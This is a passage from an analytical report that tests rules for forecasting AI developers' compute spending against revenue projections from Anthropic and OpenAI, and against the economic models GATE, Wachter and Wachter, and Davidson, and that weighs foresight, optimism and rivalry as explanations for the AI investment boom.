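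Growing 80-fold in a year means tripling every quarter, and growing tenfold means multiplying by 1.8 every quarter. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the start of the year. Tenfold annual growth, the top of its range, would have brought it to $16 billion by the end of March, but it reached $30 billion. Booked revenue grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.3 from the previous quarter, or 29-fold at an annual rate.

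Growth then slowed, but the run rate still reached $81 billion by the end of October, compared with the $61 billion that a steady tenfold pace would have produced. If it rises by another $10 billion in each of the last two months, it will end the year at about 11 times its starting level. thezvi quotes someone who had bet against tenfold growth in 2026 and still gave himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning. Anthropic's range was therefore fairly close for the year as a whole, but much of the growth came in the first three months, before the company could add enough compute.

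A planning range is also hard to use in a rule that takes a single figure for expected revenue. Amodei had said in February that he would not buy compute for continued tenfold growth, because the company could go bankrupt if growth fell short. A developer that fears bankruptcy more than lost sales will order less compute than its average revenue forecast would justify, and k will reflect that caution.

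### Scoring the rule

Scoring this rule the same way as the revenue-tied rules requires using only projections made around the start of each year. Anthropic's February 2025 projections don't include 2026, but a constant growth rate from $2.2 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2027 implies $5.1 billion for 2026. For 2027, the November 2025 projection was $38.9 billion.

OpenAI's expected revenue for 2027 is less clear. The Decoder reports that OpenAI needed at least $100 billion in revenue in 2028 to meet investors' expectations, which implies about $51 billion in 2027 if revenue grows at a constant rate from $13 billion in 2025. DonanımHaber projects that OpenAI will reach $100 billion by 2027.

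The table shows two constant values of k and a third that changes each year. The changing k is last year's spending divided by the revenue expected for this year. For Anthropic in 2026, that is $7.33 billion / $15.2 billion = 0.48. Multiplying by $38.9 billion gives a forecast of $18.8 billion, compared with estimated spending of $29–36 billion.

| | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 | OpenAI 2025 | OpenAI 2026, plan |
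|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue expected for the following year | $5.1 billion | $38.9 billion | $29.4 billion | $51–100 billion |
| Underprediction factor, k = 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.5–1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Underprediction factor, k = 1 | 1.4 | 0.75–0.93 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.99 |
| Underprediction factor, updated k | 1.3 | 1.5–1.9 | 1.1 | 0.87–1.7 |

The row for k = 1 also shows the value of k that would have matched spending exactly, which ranges from about 0.5 to 1.4. This value varies far less than the ratio of spending to past revenue.

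Over the three company-years used to compare the other rules, the typical miss is a factor of 1.2–1.6 with k = 1 and 1.3–1.6 with the updated k. These misses are much smaller than those of the fixed share at s = 1, but similar to those of the trend benchmark (1.4–1.5) and of the accelerator at v = 2 when it uses run rates. Using expected revenue largely corrects the level of the forecast, but it adds little for a forecaster who already knows what the company spent in the last two years.

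The updated version does well partly because the projections were wrong. It assumes that spending grows as fast as expected revenue, and Anthropic expected revenue to grow 2.3-fold a year in early 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Its spending grew 3.1-fold in 2025 and about four- to fivefold in 2026. Both rates are much closer to the expected revenue growth than to the actual twelvefold growth, as they would be if Anthropic had bought compute for the revenue it expected. But any rule that assumed spending would grow two- to fourfold a year would have scored about as well.

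The date of the projection matters as much as the choice of k. Anthropic's 2025 spending was 1.4 times the 2026 revenue implied by its February projection, but only 0.48 times the figure it gave in November. At k = 1, switching from the February figure to the November one would change the forecast from too low to about double actual spending.

### Projections are written to raise money

In August 2026, Anthropic was projecting $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028. Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* reported that bankers and investors were valuing the company at a multiple of its forecast revenue two years ahead, instead of the more usual one year. If investors pay eight dollars for each dollar of projected revenue, raising the projection by $10 billion adds $80 billion to the valuation, which gives the company an obvious reason to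 make its projection high.

The record doesn't show that bias, at least not for revenue. A company that intends to raise money repeatedly also benefits from targets it can beat, and Anthropic may simply have been surprised. Its cost projections were less cautious. The Decoder reported in November 2025 that Anthropic expected a gross margin of 50% for the year, but according to Epoch AI, the reported margin a month later was 40%. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most successful AI developers, so including projections from companies whose expected sales never came would probably make such forecasts look less reliable.

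The 2028 projection of $195 billion, which can't be tested yet, is nearly three times what Anthropic had projected for that year nine months earlier. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, sees no chance that Anthropic will meet its projections, while thezvi calls them modest in many ways. Revenue would have to reach 2.4 times October's run rate, and that growth would be slow by Anthropic's standards but extraordinary for almost any other company of its size.

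If the companies' projections always differed from their private expectations by the same proportion, the updated k would cancel out the difference, but a constant k would not. If Anthropic had privately expected twice the $38.9 billion it projected for 2027, its true k for 2026 would be 0.37–0.46 instead of 0.75–0.93.

### Compute ordered on old expectations

Anthropic bought much of its 2026 capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the test should use the revenue it expected in late 2024 and 2025. Its estimated 2026 compute spending of $29–36 billion is 2.4–3.0 times the base case for 2027 revenue that it gave in February 2025, but close to the high case of $34.5 billion. This could be because Anthropic ordered for its high case, or because it added compute after demand surged, such as the SpaceX capacity it agreed to rent in May 2026 and the $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter.

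Orders respond to new expectations much sooner than spending does. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, a 4.8-fold increase. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue grew 5.7-fold, while quarterly compute spending nearly doubled. Commitments went from 6.7 to 5.7 times annualized quarterly revenue, a steadier ratio than any found for Anthropic's yearly spending. This comparison covers only two dates, and the contracts run for up to a decade, so the ratio needs more testing before it can be used as a rule.

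It also doesn't show whether Anthropic was responding to current or expected revenue. Higher sales in early 2026 raised both, so orders would have followed in either case.

Many of the contracts hold even if expected revenue falls, but Anthropic's income is less secure. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, note that many of its customers can leave at any time. According to Sacra, in September 2026 Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet booked. That is a fifth of the $69.8 billion it then owed for compute and other commitments over the next twelve months. The rest depends on future sales or money from investors. Because many of the contracts would still hold in a downturn, spending would stay high for a while after expected revenue fell, and the rule would underestimate it.

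### Does revenue follow compute?

More compute can itself produce more revenue. When demand exceeds supply, as Anthropic says it has, additional chips let the company serve customers it would otherwise turn away. 22V Research (2026) uses this reasoning to forecast large revenue growth for Anthropic, based on 5 gigawatts of demand for Broadcom-supplied chips in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. The forecast takes customer demand as given. The main uncertainties are how much of the compute serves paying customers, how fully Anthropic uses it, how many tokens (the units of text that models process) each watt produces, and the price per token.

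A revenue projection calculated from planned compute spending would fit the expected-revenue rule perfectly without causing any of that spending. Suppose a developer decides to buy $10 billion of compute because its researchers want it. Its finance team assumes that each dollar of compute brings in $2 the following year, so it projects $20 billion in revenue. The next year the researchers want $30 billion of compute, and the projection rises to $60 billion. Spending is half of projected revenue both times, so the rule fits with k = 0.5, although expected revenue had no influence on either budget.

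Anthropic's first quarter of 2026 helps show whether revenue growth drives compute spending or the reverse. Revenue rose 132% from the previous quarter while compute spending rose only 15%, so extra capacity can't explain most of the jump in revenue. The larger increases in compute spending came afterward, at 64% in the second quarter and 78% in the third.

Over a longer period, though, the compute came first. Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration began when coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic had to pay for the research behind that model before it could sell the model. Epoch AI and OpenAI's Friar describe much the same cycle, in which compute leads to better models, better models to revenue, and revenue to more compute. Yearly totals can't separate cause from effect in that cycle. A chip delivery delay unrelated to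 demand would be more informative. If sales stalled until the chips arrived and then jumped, capacity was limiting revenue. If the developer kept ordering more throughout the delay, expected revenue would explain its spending better than current sales.

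## Testing economic models in which investors look ahead

Economic models in which investors look ahead can overestimate AI spending by as much as the crudest revenue rule underestimates it. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 60 times what the largest technology companies spent on capital equipment that year. A 2026 model by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter matches total spending, but only because they chose its main parameter to produce that match. When fitted only to spending in 2024 and 2025, the model forecasts less than a third of what the five largest companies are expected to spend in 2026 (own calculations).

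### How GATE turns dollars into output

The model in *GATE* (2025) calculates investment, which most AI forecasts take as given. A single planner decides how much the world consumes, invests in AI and invests in everything else, to maximize the value today of all the consumption a typical household will ever enjoy. In the basic version, the planner knows the future with certainty.

An extra dollar of AI investment works through the model in four steps.

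1. The planner buys chips, chip factories and data centers, and pays for research. Better hardware improves only newly bought chips, but better software makes every existing chip more useful. The combined result is "effective compute", or operations adjusted for the quality of the algorithms.
2. The planner divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. More training lets AI do more kinds of task. More running provides more "digital workers" for each of those tasks.
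3. Digital workers, people, machines and natural resources together produce output.
4. Part of that output pays for more AI, and the cycle repeats.

Two things slow the cycle. Expanding quickly costs more per unit than expanding slowly, so the planner can't build everything at once. Tasks also depend on each other, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the strength of this second effect and defaults to −0.65.

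Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives a formula for the most that automation can achieve under such bottlenecks. If AI does a share *x* of all tasks, and unlimited AI labor is available for them, output rises at most by a factor of

*(1 − x)^−(1 + 1/|ρ|)*

With GATE's default settings, automating 30% of tasks could multiply output by up to 2.5, and automating 50% could multiply it by up to 5.8 (own calculations, ignoring shortages of machines and buildings). Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that yearly growth in GATE can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

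The planner spends so much because full automation would be so valuable. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho argue that full automation would capture much of that. Suppose investing $25 trillion today brought full automation forward by one year, and that extra year was worth $50 trillion. At a discount rate of 5%, the investment would break even if the gain came 14 years later. At the 15% return that Wachter and Wachter assume for AI equipment, the gain would have to come within five years (own calculations).

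### Sixty times actual spending

The next table compares GATE's recommended AI investment under different settings with the five largest technology companies' 2025 capex of $416 billion. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gave a slightly lower default figure than Potlogea and Ho did three months later. The ratios and the $16 trillion figure are this report's calculations.

| Version of GATE | Share of world output | AI investment in 2025 | Multiple of actual capex |
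|---|---|---|---|
| Default, March 2025 | 20% | nearly $20 trillion | 48 |
| Default, June 2025 | 24% | $25 trillion | 60 |
| With investors ignoring some benefits of research | almost unchanged | about $25 trillion | about 60 |
| With that and uncertainty about automation | about 15% | about $16 trillion | 38 |

The comparison is inexact because GATE's investment includes chip factories and research, which the five companies' capex mostly leaves out, while their capex includes Amazon's warehouses. But even if the world's true AI investment in 2025 was $1 trillion, GATE's optimum would still be 25 times higher. At 70% growth a year, capex would take almost eight years to grow sixtyfold (own calculations).

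For comparison, the world invests about 24% of its output in buildings, machinery and equipment of every kind. GATE's planner would have to divert most of that investment to AI within a year, so the model's costs of fast expansion are probably too low.

### Why a planner's optimum is not a forecast

Unlike a company, a planner decides how much the whole world saves and counts every benefit of AI as a return, whoever receives it. A company has to persuade investors to give it money and then earn enough from customers to pay them back.

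Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors want a 15% return, so $1 of equipment has to earn about 40 cents a year after running costs. For the $25 trillion of equipment in GATE, that comes to $10 trillion a year, or a fifth of the world's wages. The $416 billion that the companies spent requires only $166 billion a year, or a third of 1% of wages (own calculations). Most of the early investment in GATE comes before AI produces much of value, and a planner can accept that delay more easily than a lender can.

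The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, notes that a planner and a market would choose the same investment if people could trade every relevant risk and good, and if companies could charge for all the benefits of their research. Neither condition holds for AI. GATE's developers chose a planner to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about AI markets, and they advise against reading the results as precise predictions.

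The sixtyfold gap shows that GATE's investment figure is useless as a forecast of what companies will spend, though it doesn't refute GATE as a description of what would be best for the world. GATE's growth forecasts have the same problem because they depend on that investment. The default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

### What the optional settings change

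One option assumes that whoever pays for AI research ignores some of its benefits, for instance because competitors copy the results. When Potlogea and Ho set the gap between the full and the private value of research at 10, modeled investment in 2025 barely changed, possibly because the option reduces the payoff from research but not from buying chips and data centers.

Uncertainty about how much work AI can do has a larger effect. In this version, investors initially think there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can eventually do all of them, and they revise these odds as they see results. Adding this uncertainty to the research option cuts predicted investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. That is still 38 times too high, because a 50% chance of automating all work is worth a great deal.

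A third option prevents people from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs, which makes the bottlenecks worse. With all three options on, world output still grows 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho list other possible reasons for the gap. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits. They may doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, and GATE leaves out the robots this work would need. They may also dislike risks whose odds nobody knows, or copy what others do. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

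That inference is weak because a model that misses by a factor of 60 for unknown reasons could be leaving out something that makes the extra investment a bad idea. Golub also points out that companies ignore AI's harms, including the loss of control over weapons and political instability, as well as its benefits, so a planner might want less AI research than companies now pay for. He adds that companies may overinvest early in markets where the winner takes most of the profit, to strengthen their claim to it.

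### Working backward from spending to productivity

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use companies' investment to infer how much more productive those companies expect AI equipment to be. They assume that companies don't knowingly waste money. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. AI output depends on productivity *z* and capital *K*:

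*Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)*

In this model, productivity is usually flat but occasionally jumps in a "boom". A boom makes each piece of equipment more valuable, so companies want more of it. The amount they want rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, they want 2.7 times as much equipment.

The calculation takes four steps.

1. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had $155 billion of capex in 2022. If that just replaced worn-out equipment, and equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of it.
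2. Their capex from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, including forecasts for the last two years.
3. That sum has to pay for the expansion as well as for replacing equipment in all four years.
4. The boom that makes the numbers balance is (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69.

The size of the implied boom does not depend on the return investors require, provided it stays constant, because the same return applies before and after the boom. It depends much more on how much of the 2022 capex was for AI. Wachter and Wachter count all of it, including Amazon's warehouses. If only half was for AI and the other half stayed constant, the implied boom would be 4.4-fold (own calculation).

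About three quarters of the $2,452 billion is capex for 2026 and 2027, which was unspent or only partly spent when the paper came out in June 2026. The $755 billion for 2026 comes mostly from company guidance. Wachter and Wachter estimated the $1,090 billion for 2027 from contracts and other company statements. If capex in 2027 only matches 2026, the boom shrinks to 2.4-fold (own calculation).

### Testing the model on years it has not seen

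Wachter and Wachter chose the size of the boom so that the model would reproduce the four-year total exactly, so that match is not evidence for the model. Its yearly pattern is wrong. With no delays in building, it predicts that companies would spend $1.2 trillion in 2024 and then $417 billion a year to replace worn-out equipment (own calculations). They actually spent $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and capex then accelerated instead of falling. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this version can't match the timing.

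A fairer test fits the boom only to data from before the forecast year. The next table shows the results of this test using the paper's formula and capex figures, adjusted for the number of years (own calculations).

| Years used to fit the boom | Implied boom | Forecast for the next year | Actual or expected capex | Underprediction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.1-fold | $173 billion | $381 billion | 2.2 |
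| 2024–2025 | 1.4-fold | $214 billion | $755 billion | 3.5 |
| 2024–2026 | 2.0-fold | $305 billion | $1,090 billion | 3.6 |

The forecasts are too low because companies in the model finish adjusting at once, so each year's spending is treated as the end of the expansion. The trend benchmark, which does not account for productivity, was within 10% of the same companies' capex in 2025 and 2026. The model's designers did not intend it for this use, but the test shows that the fitted total provides little evidence of the model's ability to forecast.

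The paper does contain a forecast that later data can test. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030. Companies would want extra equipment ready in case the 2029 boom comes, so without building delays their capex would reach $1.7 trillion in 2028. The analysts' consensus forecast for that year is $1.1–1.2 trillion.

### The growth that follows

The model's AI sector produced about 3% of US output before the boom. If that sector grows 2.7-fold while everything else stays the same, total output rises by about 5%. Further booms would add much more.

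| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Added to GDP | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | $3,192 billion |

The probability-weighted average is 26% (own calculation). Only the first row follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50% chance of each further boom because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Even the figure in the first row is far above the estimate they cite from the economist Daron Acemoglu, a productivity rise of about 0.7% over ten years.

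The yearly chance of a boom after 2030 is based on stock prices. The dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 1.06% in May 2026. If shareholders require a return of about 8%, dividends have to grow about 7% a year to justify the price. The chance is set at 4% because a 2.7-fold boom then gives average growth of 0.04 × 1.69 = 6.8% a year. The method assumes that stock prices are right, so it can't help decide whether AI stocks are in a bubble.

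### Davidson's threshold

In Davidson's 2023 model, investment speeds up when the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. He assumes this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they gave them priority. The model has no investors who calculate returns, which Davidson lists among its limitations.

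Before that point, hardware research grows about 4% a year and software research about 20%. Afterward they grow 17% and 25%, and the world's spending on compute doubles every three years. The largest training run also takes up a growing share of that compute. Davidson puts the growth of this share at "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but a continuous growth rate of 72% doubles a quantity in a year. Depending on which figure is used, and including the growth in total spending, the cost of the largest run rises 2.6-fold to 3.8-fold a year (own calculation).

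| | Davidson's yearly growth after the threshold | Growth in 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 1.26-fold | 1.7-fold (capex of the five largest technology companies) |
| Cost of the largest training run | 2.6- to 3.8-fold | 3.5-fold (Epoch AI's trend in training costs) |
| Hardware research | about 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold (Nvidia's research spending) |
| Software research | about 1.3-fold | no comparable figure |

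The growth rates for capex and Nvidia are this report's calculations from annual reports and, for 2026, capex forecasts. Nvidia's figure covers only the two fiscal years from January 2023 to January 2025, when the company was gaining market share, so hardware research as a whole probably grew more slowly. There is no comparable figure for software research because Davidson's rate is for human labor, while the usable company data cover research compute.

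Davidson's rate for the largest run fits well, but his rate for total spending is too low. Capex rose fivefold between 2023 and 2026, while at his rate it would have doubled, so his forecast for 2026 is too low by a factor of 2.5 (own calculation). He based the spending rate on past semiconductor sales, chip factory construction times and the growth of wartime munitions production, but companies expanded faster than those precedents implied.

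The acceleration also seems to have come before AI reached Davidson's threshold, the ability to automate 6% of cognitive tasks. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his post about the report, equates 6% of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion a year of economic value. In June 2026, AI revenue was running at around $175 billion a year, about a seventeenth of that. But revenue only measures what customers buy, and AI may already have been able to automate 6% of tasks before most companies had reorganized their work to use it.

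If the threshold was lower than 6%, investors responded to early signs of AI's value. That fits the view that expectations drive spending, but Davidson's model doesn't test it. He says the extra money could come from reinvested AI revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations.

### Foresight, optimism or rivalry

Companies could have spent far more than their AI revenue justified for any of three reasons. They may have judged future demand correctly, they may have overestimated it, or they may have judged it correctly but spent more than they would have without competitors.

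So far, the evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic supports foresight over excessive optimism, because their revenue matched or beat every projection with a known outcome. But much of the equipment bought in 2026 has to earn back its cost between 2027 and 2030, and the sample contains only two companies, both successful. GATE implies that investors who were certain of full automation and expected to keep the gains would have spent many times more than anyone did, which rules out that extreme form of foresight.

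In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI sector produces about $870 billion a year before the boom and $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027, an increase of about $1.5 trillion. Actual AI revenue in mid-2026 was $175 billion, or 12% of that increase. Even if it tripled every year, it would reach only $0.9 trillion by the end of 2027 (own calculations). The true shortfall may be smaller, because the $175 billion leaves out the revenue AI adds to advertising and online retail. Still, Wachter and Wachter note that the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

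Rivalry alone can raise spending, even when every company judges the market correctly. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will be worth $100 billion to a single winner. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so each can reasonably spend up to $20 billion, and together they may spend $100 billion. A company without competitors might have built the same product for $30 billion. If each company is also too optimistic about itself and believes its chance is 40%, together they may spend $200 billion to win the same $100 billion.

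Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed such research races in 1980, and Wachter and Wachter discuss that analysis as a possible objection to their own argument. To test the objection, Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company as if that company expected to be the only survivor.

| Company | Capex in 2022 | Capex in 2024–2027, partly forecast | Implied boom |
|---|---|---|---|
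| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0-fold |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6-fold |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1-fold |

Every company's spending implies at least a doubling, which Wachter and Wachter take as a sign that the boom is large even without assuming that all five survive. But the check doesn't remove the effect of rivalry. A company that expects to take customers from the other four would also invest as if its equipment were about to become much more valuable, and all five could expect this even though they can't all be right. Oracle's figure probably reflects its expansion in a business where it used to be small more than a belief that AI will raise productivity sixfold.

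Companies' spending could also understate the boom they expect. Cautious managers may invest less than the opportunity justifies, and a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different expectations about returns, projections and reactions to competitors.

| Evidence | Foresight | Excessive optimism | Rivalry |
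|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime return on equipment bought in a given year | Near the cost of capital on average | Below it for most buyers | High for winners, with losses for the others |
| Companies' revenue projections | Too low about as often as too high | Mostly too high | Add up to more than the market can support |
| A competitor leaves the market | The others expand to serve its customers | Little change until sales disappoint | Total spending falls although demand has not |

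The revenue that Anthropic projects for 2028 and the minimum revenue that OpenAI needs that year add up to about $300 billion, or 0.6% of the world's wages (own calculation). That total isn't obviously impossible, so the two companies' projections don't yet show that they are counting on the same customers. Including Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would make the test stricter, but they don't publish comparable projections.

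Returns are the most direct evidence, but they arrive late and can mislead. Wachter and Wachter's model produces unused data centers even when companies make no mistakes, so unused data centers alone would not prove there was a bubble. In the version without building delays, companies own almost $3 trillion of equipment in 2029 because they see a 50% chance of another boom. If no boom comes by 2030, which has a one in four chance of happening, they need only $1.8 trillion, and about 40% of their equipment is surplus. Because the equipment loses value so quickly, the surplus would disappear in a little under two years if they stopped buying (own calculations). A single bust could therefore be bad luck, but several years of poor returns from different generations of chips would be much harder to explain without excessive optimism.

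Interest rates are of limited use for testing these models. People who expect to be richer save less today, so a widely expected boom should raise the rate on safe loans. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation with moderate risk aversion, that rate is 3.6% without AI, 3.8% with no further booms and 4.2% with two. Inflation or government borrowing can easily move rates by as much.

The clearest evidence on rivalry would come from a company cutting its spending for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a lawsuit or a failed chip design. If competitors then spent less while their own customers kept buying more, that would show they had been spending partly to keep up. Annual capex totals can't provide this evidence, because all the large companies have been expanding at the same time.

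### What research on an AI bubble finds

A bubble usually refers to prices, not spending, but the two are connected. A high share price lets a company raise more money for each share it sells. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* defines a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash flows can't justify, and measures it as

*residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated fundamental value)*

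A positive result can mean that investors are too optimistic or that the analyst's estimate is too low. Suppose a company pays its owners $1 billion a year and investors require a 10% return. The company is worth $20 billion if the payments grow 5% a year forever and $33 billion if they grow 7%. If the share price values it at $30 billion, an analyst who assumes 5% growth will find the price 50% too high, and one who assumes 7% will find it 10% too low (own calculation). The financial economist Eugene Fama has pointed out that any test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to estimate the right price.

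Other methods use only price movements. Some statistical tests detect growth too explosive to continue, and others look for accelerating swings like those that have preceded crashes. These tests can identify unstable prices but can't prove that investors are irrational. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* therefore recommends combining them with estimates of value, measures of investor enthusiasm and calculations of how soon capex pays for itself.

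It concluded, as of May 2026, that the largest suppliers of AI infrastructure had high profit margins and enough revenue to support much of their value, but that privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects looked more like a bubble. Anthropic has since reported far higher revenue and gone public, so the conclusion about model developers may already be out of date for the largest of them.

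Research on earlier technology booms is also inconclusive. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2009 that prices can rise and crash like a bubble while investors rationally learn how much a new technology is worth. Robin Greenwood and colleagues found in 2019 that a crash is more likely after a sharp rise in an industry's share prices, but that returns are not lower on average.
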